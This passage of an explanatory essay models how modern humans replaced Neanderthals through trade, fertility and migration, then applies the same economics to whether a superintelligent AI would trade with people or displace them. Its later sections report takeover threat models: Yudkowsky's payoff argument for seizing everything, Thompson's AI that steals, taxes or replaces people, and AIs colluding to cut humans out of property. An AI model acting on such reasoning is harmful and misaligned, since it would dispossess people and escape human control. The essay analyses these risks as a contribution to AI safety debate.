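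The cultural advantage is also in doubt. In the Levant, the two groups' tools were indistinguishable in the period before the replacement, as Kolodny and Feldman (2017) point out in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*. The full set of new tools and art did not reach Siberia, East Asia and Australia until 10,000 to 20,000 years after the Neanderthals had gone. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that meeting another kind of human and moving into new territory may have caused Europe's burst of invention, in which case some of the culture that supposedly helped modern humans replace the Neanderthals was a result of meeting them.

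### Trade among modern humans

The economists Horan, Bulte and Shogren argued in *How trade saved humanity from biological exclusion* (2005) that modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals even if they were physically worse hunters. In their model, both groups hunt the same animals, and the group that gets more food per person has more children. Without trade, the biologically more efficient group drives the other to extinction. But if modern humans divide up their work and trade what they produce, they can make up for their disadvantage and drive out the Neanderthals instead.

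Suppose one modern human can bring home 6 kilograms of meat in a day and another can bring home 2, and either can prepare two hides in a day. If both spend half the day hunting and half preparing hides, they have 4 kilograms of meat and two hides between them. If the better hunter only hunts and the other only prepares hides, they have 6 kilograms and the same two hides. A pair of Neanderthals who hunt 25% better but don't specialise get 5 kilograms and two hides. The modern humans eat better, raise more children and leave fewer animals for the Neanderthals.

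The model assumes that modern humans traded and Neanderthals did not. If Neanderthals had traded instead, the same equations would have favoured them, so the mathematics can't show which group did. A post on Econlib (2005), an economics blog, criticised the paper for "a high ratio of superfluous math to convincing evidence". The criticism is fair if we take the model as an explanation of what happened, because the equations establish only that exchange within a group can outweigh a physical disadvantage, which was not in doubt.

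Horan and his colleagues recognised that they also had to explain why only one group traded. In a follow-up, *Coevolutionary Investments in Human Speech and Trade*, Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2006) argued that trade is worth more to each person when more people do it, so a population can get stuck without it. Speech makes trade easier, and trade makes speech more useful. They thought modern humans were more likely to escape this trap because Africa's climate supported denser populations. If so, trade was partly a result of population density, which would have been an advantage even without trade.

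### Who exchanged what?

The evidence for long-distance exchange is better for modern humans than for Neanderthals, but much of it dates from well before or after the Neanderthals disappeared. Horan and colleagues cite signs of trading networks about 130,000 years ago. Shogren also points to the Aurignacian and Gravettian cultures of Europe, whose people obtained raw materials from far away. The Aurignacian overlapped with the last Neanderthals, but the Gravettian began several thousand years after they disappeared, so it can't have contributed to their extinction.

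Neanderthals made most of their tools from stone found within about 20 kilometres, but some pieces travelled more than 100. At Fumane Cave in northern Italy, archaeologists found a fossil shell from at least 100 kilometres away that Neanderthals had coloured with red pigment. Such finds are rare. They are also hard to interpret, whether Neanderthals or modern humans left them, because a stone could have passed through a chain of exchanges or been carried the whole way by one person.

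The genetic evidence makes it harder to believe that all Neanderthals lived in isolation. Salon's *The paleoeconomic case for free trade* (2006) questions the model but still describes them as living in small groups that didn't interact with others. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 late Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France and found that groups in the Meuse valley were closely related and well connected. Chemical traces in the bones from one cave, Goyet, suggest that the Neanderthals there had come from somewhere else. That doesn't mean they came to trade, since cut and broken bones at Goyet indicate that somebody ate them.

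A difference in how the two groups divided their work has better support. In nearly all recent hunter-gatherer societies, men and women do different jobs. Kuhn and Stiner, in *What's a Mother to Do?*, argue that this arrangement appeared in Eurasia only at the beginning of the Upper Palaeolithic, the period in which modern humans spread through Europe. Neanderthal women seem to have done much the same work as the men, in a narrower economy. If so, modern humans could have gained from specialisation within a single camp, without long-distance trade.

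### Land and children

Neanderthals could also have lost by having fewer children. *Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu, 2022) models this in an economy where population grows until food runs short. Each group's overall advantage depends on its hunting skill, the work it does, how many children its members want and how much food it takes to raise each child. Neanderthals had larger bodies, so their children probably took more food to raise. Modern humans could then have won even if they were worse hunters and ate less.

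The outcome depends on how the groups divide the land. Let φ (phi) measure how strongly a group's share of the land depends on its numbers. If φ is 1, a group with twice as many people gets twice as much land. If φ is 0.5, it gets only about 1.4 times as much, so people in the smaller group have more land each, which helps them to raise children. When φ is below 1, both groups survive, and the final ratio between their populations is

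advantage^(1/[(1 − α)(1 − φ)])

where α is the weight of labour, as opposed to land, in producing food. If α is 0.5 and modern humans have a 10% advantage, the results are:

| φ | Modern humans per Neanderthal in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 |
| 0.99 | about 190 million |
| 1 | Neanderthals die out |

Depending on φ, the same 10% advantage can leave the two groups almost equal or wipe one out. When φ is 0.99, both groups technically survive in the formula, but the Neanderthal population would be impossibly small. Nobody knows what φ was, but it would have been lower if Neanderthals could hold on to mountains or forests that modern humans found hard to use.

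### Absorbed by interbreeding?

Chu (2025) added interbreeding in *A Malthusian Model of Hybridization in Human Evolution*. In each generation, a share of both groups has children with the other, and these families form a third group. Suppose 5% of the unmixed modern humans join the third group each generation, and mixed families have 3% fewer children. The unmixed group then grows at 95% of its former rate and the mixed group at 97% or more, so eventually only mixed people remain. Chu writes that, in this sense, people of mixed descent replaced both the Neanderthals and the original modern humans.

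That conclusion depends partly on how Chu defines the groups. His model puts a person with one Neanderthal grandparent in the same group as someone with one Neanderthal ancestor 200 generations back. He attributes the low share of Neanderthal DNA today to the Neanderthals' early extinction, but natural selection also removed some of that DNA. Sümer and colleagues found that most of the large regions of the genome that lack Neanderthal DNA in people today had already lost it within about 80 generations of the interbreeding.

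*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* describes absorption in the other direction, with small groups of modern humans repeatedly joining Neanderthal communities. If newcomers made up 3% of a community in every generation, its Neanderthal ancestry would fall to 22% after 50 generations and 5% after 100 (about 2,900 years). Discover's *A Math Equation May Help Solve the Neanderthal Extinction Mystery* likewise reports a dramatic change within a couple of thousand years.

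If this had happened widely, the last Neanderthals should have had a lot of modern human DNA. The genomes that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues published the following year are strong evidence against it, at least in northwestern Europe. The longest piece of possibly modern human DNA in any of these genomes was less than half as long as expected from recent mixing, and it probably came from much older contact. Dilution might still have occurred farther east or south, where geneticists have tested fewer late Neanderthals.

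### Migration and luck

Neanderthals could have disappeared even if modern humans had no advantage. Kolodny and Feldman's model starts with Europe full of Neanderthal bands and Africa full of modern human ones. At each step, a random band dies out and a copy of another band takes over its territory. Occasionally the copy comes from a band that has just arrived from Africa. All bands are equally good at surviving, so the number of modern human bands in Europe rises and falls by chance. If modern humans die out in Europe, more arrive later, but there are no Neanderthals elsewhere to return if the European ones die out, so modern humans are certain to take over eventually.

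The outcome hardly changes if Neanderthals can migrate to Africa too. If bands on both continents migrate at the same rate, the odds that modern humans are the survivors are roughly the square of the ratio of African to European bands. If Africa had three times as many bands as Europe, modern humans would be about nine times as likely as Neanderthals to be the survivors.

A process driven by luck might be too slow, so Kolodny and Feldman compared it with the archaeological record. Assuming 100 bands of 50 people and 12,000 years of coexistence, they could rule out their model only if each territory changed hands less often than about once every 500 years. But the 12,000 years covers the Levant as well as Europe, and the overlap in Europe alone was shorter.

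The model is harder to believe if there were many Neanderthals. In a version where bands could spread only to neighbouring territories, each territory typically changed hands 28 times during the replacement if Europe held 100 bands, and 694 times if it held 500. For the replacement to fit into 7,000 years, each territory would have to change hands about once every 250 years with 100 bands, and once every ten years with 500. In some recent traditional societies, between 2% and 30% of groups lost their territory in each generation, which is consistent with the first rate but far below the second. Chance sometimes made the replacement much faster in the model, and estimates of the Neanderthal population run from 5,000 to 70,000, so luck and migration alone remain a possible explanation, mainly if the population was near the low end of those estimates.

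The disappearance of the Ranis population fits this account well. Kolodny and Feldman expected some early gains by modern humans to collapse, and such collapses would be very unlikely if modern humans had a large advantage. The disappearance doesn't rule out a moderate advantage, since a few hundred people in an unfamiliar country can die out whatever their abilities.

### Were the Neanderthals dying out already?

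Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) argued in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* that Neanderthals might have died out even without competition from modern humans. Small populations suffer from inbreeding and from random runs of deaths or of births of one sex. They also suffer from Allee effects, which reduce growth when people are so few that they struggle to find mates or help one another. Modern humans might have made these problems worse by separating Neanderthal groups, without taking any of their food.

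Newer genetic evidence weakens the part about inbreeding. Neanderthals in the Altai mountains of Siberia often had closely related parents, but Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no sign of this in a well-preserved Neanderthal genome from Goyet, about 45,000 years old. Harmful mutations hadn't become more common in Neanderthals over time, and their genetic diversity hadn't fallen. Early modern humans weren't clearly better off either. Stretches of identical DNA inherited from both parents, a sign of a small population, made up 5.2% of one early modern human's genome from Ranis and 7.2% of a related woman's from what is now Czechia, compared with 7.0% in a Neanderthal from Croatia.

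Random deaths and Allee effects don't depend on inbreeding, so they could still have been enough to cause the extinction. The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. Neanderthals survived several ice ages, then disappeared within a few thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. That would be a remarkable coincidence if modern humans played no part.

Climate change faces the same objection as an explanation. In Germany, Neanderthals may have been at their most numerous just before modern humans arrived. But *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* reports that their numbers fell, perhaps because groups became cut off from one another, although the area of suitable land didn't shrink. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and modern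 humans used similar environments, as competitors would. Later simulations, described in Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction*, reproduced the rapid disappearance only when the two groups competed. Modern humans still probably caused the extinction, though the Neanderthals' small numbers must have made them easier to displace.

### How small a difference would have been enough?

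In Chu's model with φ equal to 1, the number of modern humans per Neanderthal is multiplied by the same factor in every generation. Suppose there is at first one modern human for every 100 Neanderthals. The time until there are 100 modern humans for every Neanderthal depends on that factor:

| Modern humans' advantage per generation | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 926 | 26,800 |
| 2% | 465 | 13,500 |
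| 5% | 189 | 5,500 |
| 10% | 97 | 2,800 |

To replace the Neanderthals within an overlap of 5,000 to 7,000 years, modern humans needed an advantage of about 4–5.5% per generation. That is less than 0.2% a year, which was too small for anyone alive at the time to notice.

Even smaller changes could wipe out a population that was barely replacing itself. *Living on the edge*, a study of Neanderthal birth and death rates, calculates that a 0.4% drop in the survival of young children would have led to extinction in 10,000 years (about 345 generations). A drop of just under 1.5% would have done so in less than 2,000 years (about 70 generations). Survival might have improved again as the population shrank and each family had more to eat, unless modern humans took the extra food.

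A small advantage leads to complete replacement only if the two groups compete for nearly everything. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, let b be the strength of competition between the groups relative to competition within them. If b is 0.95, a carrying capacity 6% higher is enough to eliminate the other group, but if b is 0.5, it has to be more than twice as high. The advantage also has to be large enough to outweigh luck. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that among groups of a few hundred or a few thousand people, chance could hide an advantage of up to perhaps 1%.

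The advantage could also have been much larger than 5%. Modern humans spread from the Levant into Europe at perhaps 0.4 kilometres a year, so 3,000 kilometres would have taken them 7,500 years. They may therefore have spent most of the overlap crossing the continent. If the replacement in any one valley took only 1,000 years, or 34 generations, the same calculation gives an advantage of about 30% per generation.

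The Neanderthal case makes it plausible that a modest advantage in births and deaths, kept up for 100 or 200 generations, can eliminate a population apart from a few per cent of its DNA. That advantage could have come from children who took fewer resources to raise, a better division of work or a steady supply of migrants. There is much less evidence that modern humans won because their technology was improving faster.

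## Could trade protect the slower party?

Two groups can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817. Suppose a modern human can produce 10 units of meat or 10 tools in a day, and a Neanderthal can produce 4 units of meat or 1 tool. The modern human is better at both jobs, but gives up only 1 unit of meat to make a tool, while the Neanderthal gives up 4. Economists say that the modern human has a comparative advantage in tools and the Neanderthal has one in meat.

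Suppose that without trade, the Neanderthal and the modern human each spend half the day hunting and half making tools. Both gain if they trade at a price of 2 units of meat per tool. The Neanderthal then hunts all day and buys one tool, while the modern human makes 6 tools, brings home 4 units of meat, and sells one of the tools.

| | Modern human | Neanderthal | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without trade | 5 meat, 5 tools | 2 meat, 0.5 tools | 7 meat, 5.5 tools |
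| With trade | 6 meat, 5 tools | 2 meat, 1 tool | 8 meat, 6 tools |

Any price between 1 and 4 units of meat per tool leaves both sides better off. If many modern humans competed to sell tools to a few Neanderthals, the price would fall towards 1 and the Neanderthals would get most of the benefit.

The modern human would still gain from trade after becoming more productive, but the gain would be a smaller share of output. Someone who could produce 1,000 units of meat or 1,000 tools in a day would still give up 1 unit of meat to make a tool and get 2 for it, but the profit of 1 unit would be 0.1% of a day's output instead of 10%. A Neanderthal has at most 4 units of meat a day to offer, however productive the modern human becomes.

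### When taking the land pays better

Ricardo's argument compares trading with living separately. It leaves out the possibility that one side takes what the other has. Suppose the modern humans' own hunting grounds have become crowded, so that one more hunter there brings home only 4 units of meat a day. In a Neanderthal's territory, the same hunter would bring home 10. Taking the territory is then worth 6 units a day, while trade with its owner is worth 1. Seizing the land beats trading if

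value seized − cost of conflict > gains from trade

If the deaths, injuries and lost hunting from the fight are equivalent to losing 1,000 units of meat, the extra 5 units a day will make up for the losses in 200 days. If they are equivalent to losing 20,000, it will take 11 years, and a band that doesn't plan that far ahead will go on trading.

The gains from trade, the value of the slower group's territory, and the losses from fighting for it can all change as the faster group grows. While land is plentiful, the territory is worth little and trade is the better choice. Crowding makes the territory more valuable, better tools let the faster group get more from it, and larger numbers reduce the losses from seizing it. The gains from trade can't grow as fast, because they depend on what the slower group produces. A long period of peaceful trade is therefore weak evidence that peace will last.

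European colonists in North America traded heavily with Native Americans. They bought furs for more than two centuries, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, shell beads made by native peoples, as money. Settlers still took most of the land once enough of them wanted it for farms. In 1994, the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued that settlers chose between treaties and war based on what they stood to lose from each. Early settlers had to do their own fighting and often preferred to negotiate. Battles became more common in the nineteenth century, when a standing army did the fighting and taxpayers elsewhere paid for it.

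### Crowding out without a fight

Trade might not have saved the Neanderthals even if nobody had attacked them. In the earlier example of two populations competing for food, the land could feed only 1,000 Neanderthals, and 3,000 modern humans used as much of their food as 1,500 Neanderthals would. Trade would have saved the Neanderthals only if it had raised the number the land could feed by more than half, to over 1,500.

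If trade had raised both groups' limits by the same percentage, the outcome would have been the same, because it depends on the ratio between them. The outcome would have been easier to change if the limits had been closer. For example, if the land could have fed only 2,200 modern humans, raising the Neanderthals' limit by just over 10% would have been enough. Trade does tend to help a small group more, because when there are few Neanderthals, each can find a modern human to trade with, but most modern humans can't find a Neanderthal.

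Trade can also make a food shortage worse. In the worked example, trade raises the pair's catch from 7 to 8 units of meat a day. If animals are already scarce, the extra hunting leaves fewer for everybody.

Regular trade with modern humans would probably have delayed the Neanderthals' extinction, but it could have prevented it only where Neanderthals also held land that modern humans couldn't easily take or use. Modern humans' advantage may have been only about 4–5.5% per generation, and better tools gained through trade could plausibly have let Neanderthals raise enough extra children to cancel it out. But the trade would have had to reach most Neanderthal bands, last for about 200 generations, and help them more than it helped modern humans. Nobody could have stopped one band from seizing a valley while its neighbours were trading there. More contact would probably also have meant more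 children of mixed descent, so people today might have more Neanderthal DNA.

### Would people earn enough to live on?

The arithmetic of comparative advantage applies to both people and AI systems. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* gives an example in which two countries make hot dogs and buns. Trade cuts the more productive country's working time from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. The post accepts this result but rejects the conclusion that a superintelligence would leave people alone.

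Comparative advantage ensures that there is some price at which both sides gain, but the slower side may not earn enough at that price to live on. Suppose an AI can do a person's daily work with 10 cents' worth of chips and electricity. No employer will then pay a person more than 10 cents a day for that work, which isn't enough to buy food. Something similar happened to horses and mules in the United States, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but few of those jobs earned enough to cover their feed.

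The hunter example also assumes that the number of workers is fixed. The modern human buys meat because hunting would take time away from making tools. An AI company that needs both jobs done can run a second copy of its AI. Chips and electricity are limited, so each copy could always be doing other work, but the value of that other work should fall as companies build more data centres.

People could live on income from their property instead of wages. They own the land, the factories and, for now, the chips, and an AI that respects ownership would have to pay to use them. Even then, AIs could slowly outbid them. Suppose AIs own 1% of all property at first, and their wealth grows 30% a year relative to people's. After 35 years, they would own about 99% without stealing anything. People might still be richer than they are today, unless the price of something they need, such as farmland or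 energy, has risen faster than their incomes.

### Ten for trading, a thousand for taking over

Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to take over would have no reason to settle for trade. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined an AI that has just gained a decisive lead and has goals hostile or indifferent to people's. Sharing its technology and trading is worth 10 to this AI, while taking over the universe, including the atoms that people are made of, is worth 1,000. He wrote that, as a matter of simple decision theory, the AI will take over.

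These numbers are illustrative and assume that the takeover succeeds. An AI that isn't sure of winning has to consider what happens if it fails. If failure is worth 0, attempting a takeover is better than trading whenever the chance of success is above 1%. If failure is worth −1,000, perhaps because people would destroy the AI and undo its work, the chance has to be above 50.5%. Effective enforcement can therefore deter an AI even if it values conquest a hundred times as much as trade, but this deterrent weakens as the AI's lead grows.

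Hanson had already given his main answer in *Total Tech Wars*, the post under which Yudkowsky made this comparison. He argued that most conflicts in modern societies take place within "systems of peace and property", and that the winners rarely do others much harm when they spend their gains. A company that invents a better engine could in principle hire an army, but it sells engines instead. Hanson hoped that the first companies with emulated workers would also seek profits and come to depend on one another. He agreed that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight rather than trade, but he didn't accept that a powerful new technology had to produce such an AI.

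Each argument holds under its own assumptions. Hanson's companies obey the law because someone stronger enforces it and because they need suppliers, customers and staff. Yudkowsky's AI no longer faces a stronger enforcer and expects to stop needing others. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about whether one AI can get that far ahead, and comparing payoffs can't settle that.

Some legal scholars want to bring AIs into the system of law and property before that happens. The law professor Peter Salib, interviewed in AXRP's *44* (2025), argues that AIs would be less likely to attack humanity if they could make contracts, own property and sue people. An AI that can earn what it wants has more to lose from a war. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, which presents his work with Simon Goldstein, asked whether capable AIs would soon own everything. The reply was that a key question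 is whether people will keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing some goods.

In AXRP's *48* (2026), Guive Assadi makes a related proposal to let AIs earn wages, refuse work and own stocks or land. He distinguishes it from Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which assumes AIs will still want to employ people for jobs such as maintaining data centres. Robots may eventually do that work, and peace would then depend on AIs continuing to respect the property of people they no longer need.

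### Why people don't trade with ants

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) answers a common objection to the idea of trade with a superintelligence, which is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace argues that this is more because we can't communicate with ants than because we are more powerful. Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops, or finding a leak inside a wall.

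She estimated that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 of sugar, so they might work for $5. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. At these prices, ants would be cheaper than a human cleaner. People don't hire ants because nobody can tell them what to do or make them understand that they would be paid, whereas an AI could explain to people what it wanted.

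Being much stronger than somebody doesn't make their work worthless, though people often assume it does. Force is also a poor way to get most kinds of work done. For example, people can kill a colony of ants, but they can't use that power to make the ants clean pipes.

One objection is that ants would need more than language to be useful workers. They would also have to understand new tasks, remember promises and keep them. Grace acknowledges some of these problems. A superintelligence might have similar difficulties with people, who would be slow, hard to instruct and occasionally inclined to sabotage. If one worker in a hundred tried to wreck the machines, hiring people might cost more than their work was worth.

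Other cases show that communication often isn't enough for a bargain, because the stronger side also needs a reason to prefer one. People can communicate with dogs and horses fairly well, but they own these animals, breed them for obedience and decide when they die. Beekeepers take honey from bees and leave them cheaper sugar syrup. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved and knew that those people could work for wages, but they used force because the law let them keep everything the enslaved people produced.

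Grace suggests that even an unskilled creature can trade by offering to get out of the way. If ants understood the offer, they could leave a house in return for a plate of honey. But if the honey costs $5 a day, a $10 poison that works for a year is cheaper. A weaker party can make this trade only while paying it to leave costs less than removing it by force.

She also accepts that people may eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people. Ants can reach places that human hands can't, but an advanced AI may be able to build a machine for anything a person does. Her argument is strongest for a period when AI is very powerful but still needs people for some tasks, and nobody knows how long that would last.

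### Three reasons for a powerful AI to hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, first written in 2025), Thompson works out what a selfish superintelligence would do if people still produced something it wanted. The example is an AI that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. If a government can punish theft at a reasonable cost, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the government's power to punish and looks for other reasons the AI might not take everything.

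The first is **escape to rival AIs**. Suppose several AIs each control an area, and people can move some of their production from one to another. If the local AI takes everything, people leave and it gets little from then on. If it takes a smaller share, they stay. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, F what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets in every period if it holds back. Let δ (delta) be the value it puts on a unit of zinc next period, compared with a unit now. It holds back if

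δ(S − F) ≥ S − T

If an AI takes everything, it gains S = 10 once and F = 1 in each later period. If it holds back and trades, it gains T = 4 in every period. Holding back is worth at least as much as taking everything when δ, the weight the AI gives each period relative to the one before, is at least two-thirds. With a δ of 0.9, holding back is worth 40 in total and taking everything is worth 19.

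The second is **a monopolist's interest in continued output**. If there is only one AI, people can't escape it, but they will produce less zinc if they can't keep any. The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a bandit who settles and rules a territory may treat its people better than one passing through. The same inequality applies, but F is now what discouraged people still produce. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, so it would probably tax people instead of robbing them.

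The third is **trade on credit**, which applies to an AI that has only one chance to take anything. It can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet. If people produce only what they need to survive, the AI has to pay in advance for anything more. It will pay if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as what it could get by ignoring people and working on something else. Thompson adapted this from a study of precolonial west central Africa, where producers used credit to trade with bandits stronger than themselves.

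Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't escape, and the AI is too impatient to care about later output. So a powerful, selfish AI would not necessarily take everything immediately.

Survival under these conditions could still be grim. In the first two cases, the AI never trades, because it always gains more by skimming or taxing. Thompson accepts that the argument also covers slavery, in which a patient AI would give its slaves food, health care and education to the extent that these increased what it could extract from them.

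### What if people no longer produce anything useful?

Thompson's result depends on people producing something the AI can't get another way with fewer resources. In a footnote, he justifies this with comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better at making zinc than people are, its processing power might be more valuable for designing spacecraft. But the AI could instead use the land, energy and metal that support people to build machines that make zinc.

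This option can reverse the effect of patience. Suppose the AI in the example can take everything and spend 30 units on machines that will produce 6 units in every later period. Its total gains are then:

| Value of next period's zinc (δ) | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 8 | −14 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 40 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 109 | 400 | 574 |

An impatient AI steals, a moderately patient one taxes, and a very patient one replaces people, because machines produce more in the long run. The numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds whenever machines eventually produce more than people can pay in taxes. Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire by making them more likely to steal. Training them to be patient could also backfire if they can replace people.

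People can escape an AI by moving to a rival only if the rival wants what they produce, and they can take their skills with them but not their land. The AIs must also keep competing, and Thompson names collusion between them as one way people could lose this protection. People's threat to produce only enough to survive works only if they cooperate very broadly or if there is a shortage that no small group of them could relieve. The threat has no force if the AI can do without their output, and making it is dangerous if the AI wants the land they live on.

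Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that greater damage would give them a stronger incentive to find a way to pay. But they would still need something the AI wants and a way to hold it to the agreement.

### When AI depends on people for repairs

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a model of natural selection to study which kinds of AI become more common if some spend resources helping people and others spend everything on copying themselves. The model doesn't assume that AIs plan or bargain.

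In each generation of AI, there is a chance p of a disaster that hits every copy of a model at once, such as a fault in its shared software. People help AIs recover, and they try to favour those that have been helpful. Being helpful costs an AI a fraction c of its resources in normal times, but works as insurance against disasters. If people offer no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that spreads fastest is

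p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative. Here s is how accurately people direct their help to the right AIs, and h is how well AIs can repair themselves, compared with how well people can repair them. Suppose disasters strike in 2% of AI generations and being helpful costs 10% of an AI's resources. The model then gives these shares of helpful behaviour:

| Accuracy of human help (s) | No self-repair (h = 0) | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
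|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Helpful behaviour disappears once AIs can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can, even if people never make a mistake. It also disappears if people are right less than about 86% of the time, even if AIs can't repair themselves at all.

Both conditions could get worse over time. AIs may gain more by investing in their own repairs than by earning people's help. A growing AI population may also have to share a fixed amount of human help, leaving less for each copy. Checking which AIs deserve help takes effort but benefits everybody, so people have a reason to leave it to others.

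Even if some helpful behaviour survives, there may not be enough of it to keep people alive. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of disasters, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of runs. In the model, AIs that couldn't repair themselves at all couldn't drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapsed as the number of people fell.

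The model describes rewards for good behaviour, not buying and selling. Lo and Zhao say its thresholds aren't forecasts. Nobody knows the real values of p, c or h, and an AI that could foresee the effects of selection might act quite differently. But their main finding doesn't depend on exact numbers. Even if AIs need people in general, they have no reason to treat people well if people help every AI equally. People have influence only if they can give or withhold something the AIs need, depending on how each AI behaves.

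### Bargains that leave people out

AIs could trade for the same reasons as the two hunters. Different systems would own different chips, factories and data, and a war between equals would destroy much of what they were fighting over. Hanson suggested that AIs might also find it easier than people to make trustworthy agreements, since they could reveal parts of their minds to show they were sincere. If so, trade could prevent any one AI from dominating the rest.

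Trade wouldn't necessarily protect people. Suppose two equally strong AIs control resources worth 40 each, and people own another 20. A war between the AIs would destroy 30, and the winner would take the remaining 70, so each AI can expect 35 on average. If they avoid war, each has 40 if they respect people's property, or 50 if they divide it between them. Both outcomes are better for the AIs than war, but they will leave people's property alone only if taking it would cost each of them more than 10.

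Yudkowsky feared this outcome even if AI progress didn't favour a single project. He told Hanson that AIs would have "no trouble coordinating to cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems", because they could inspect one another's source code and monitor all their investments at once. Hanson thought future societies would refuse to enforce rules that gave most of their income to a few old, unproductive owners. But he expected them to protect more limited rights, such as ownership of land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even a tiny share of such a rich economy would be plenty for people to live on.

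In the example, Hanson's argument implies that each AI would lose more than 10 by robbing people, because each would wonder whether it would be robbed next. That is plausible if the AIs differ greatly in strength and the weaker ones see the treatment of people's rights as a sign of how their own will be treated. It is less plausible if the AIs can draw a clear line between themselves and people. Hanson also expected future societies to cancel the largest claims of old owners, and AIs that could agree on that could probably agree to cancel the small claims too. The small claims would be cheaper to honour, but the AIs would still need a reason to honour them.

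Human powers have made bargains of this kind. Fourteen states, none of them African, met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The European powers largely avoided fighting one another over the continent, and by 1914 they controlled about nine-tenths of it. They respected one another's claims but not those of the people who already lived there, many of whom had traded with Europeans for centuries.

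Some people might be part of a bargain among AIs. If each AI still served the company or government that owned it, the owners would share in whatever it gained. Everyone else would depend on what those owners, or the AIs, chose to leave them.
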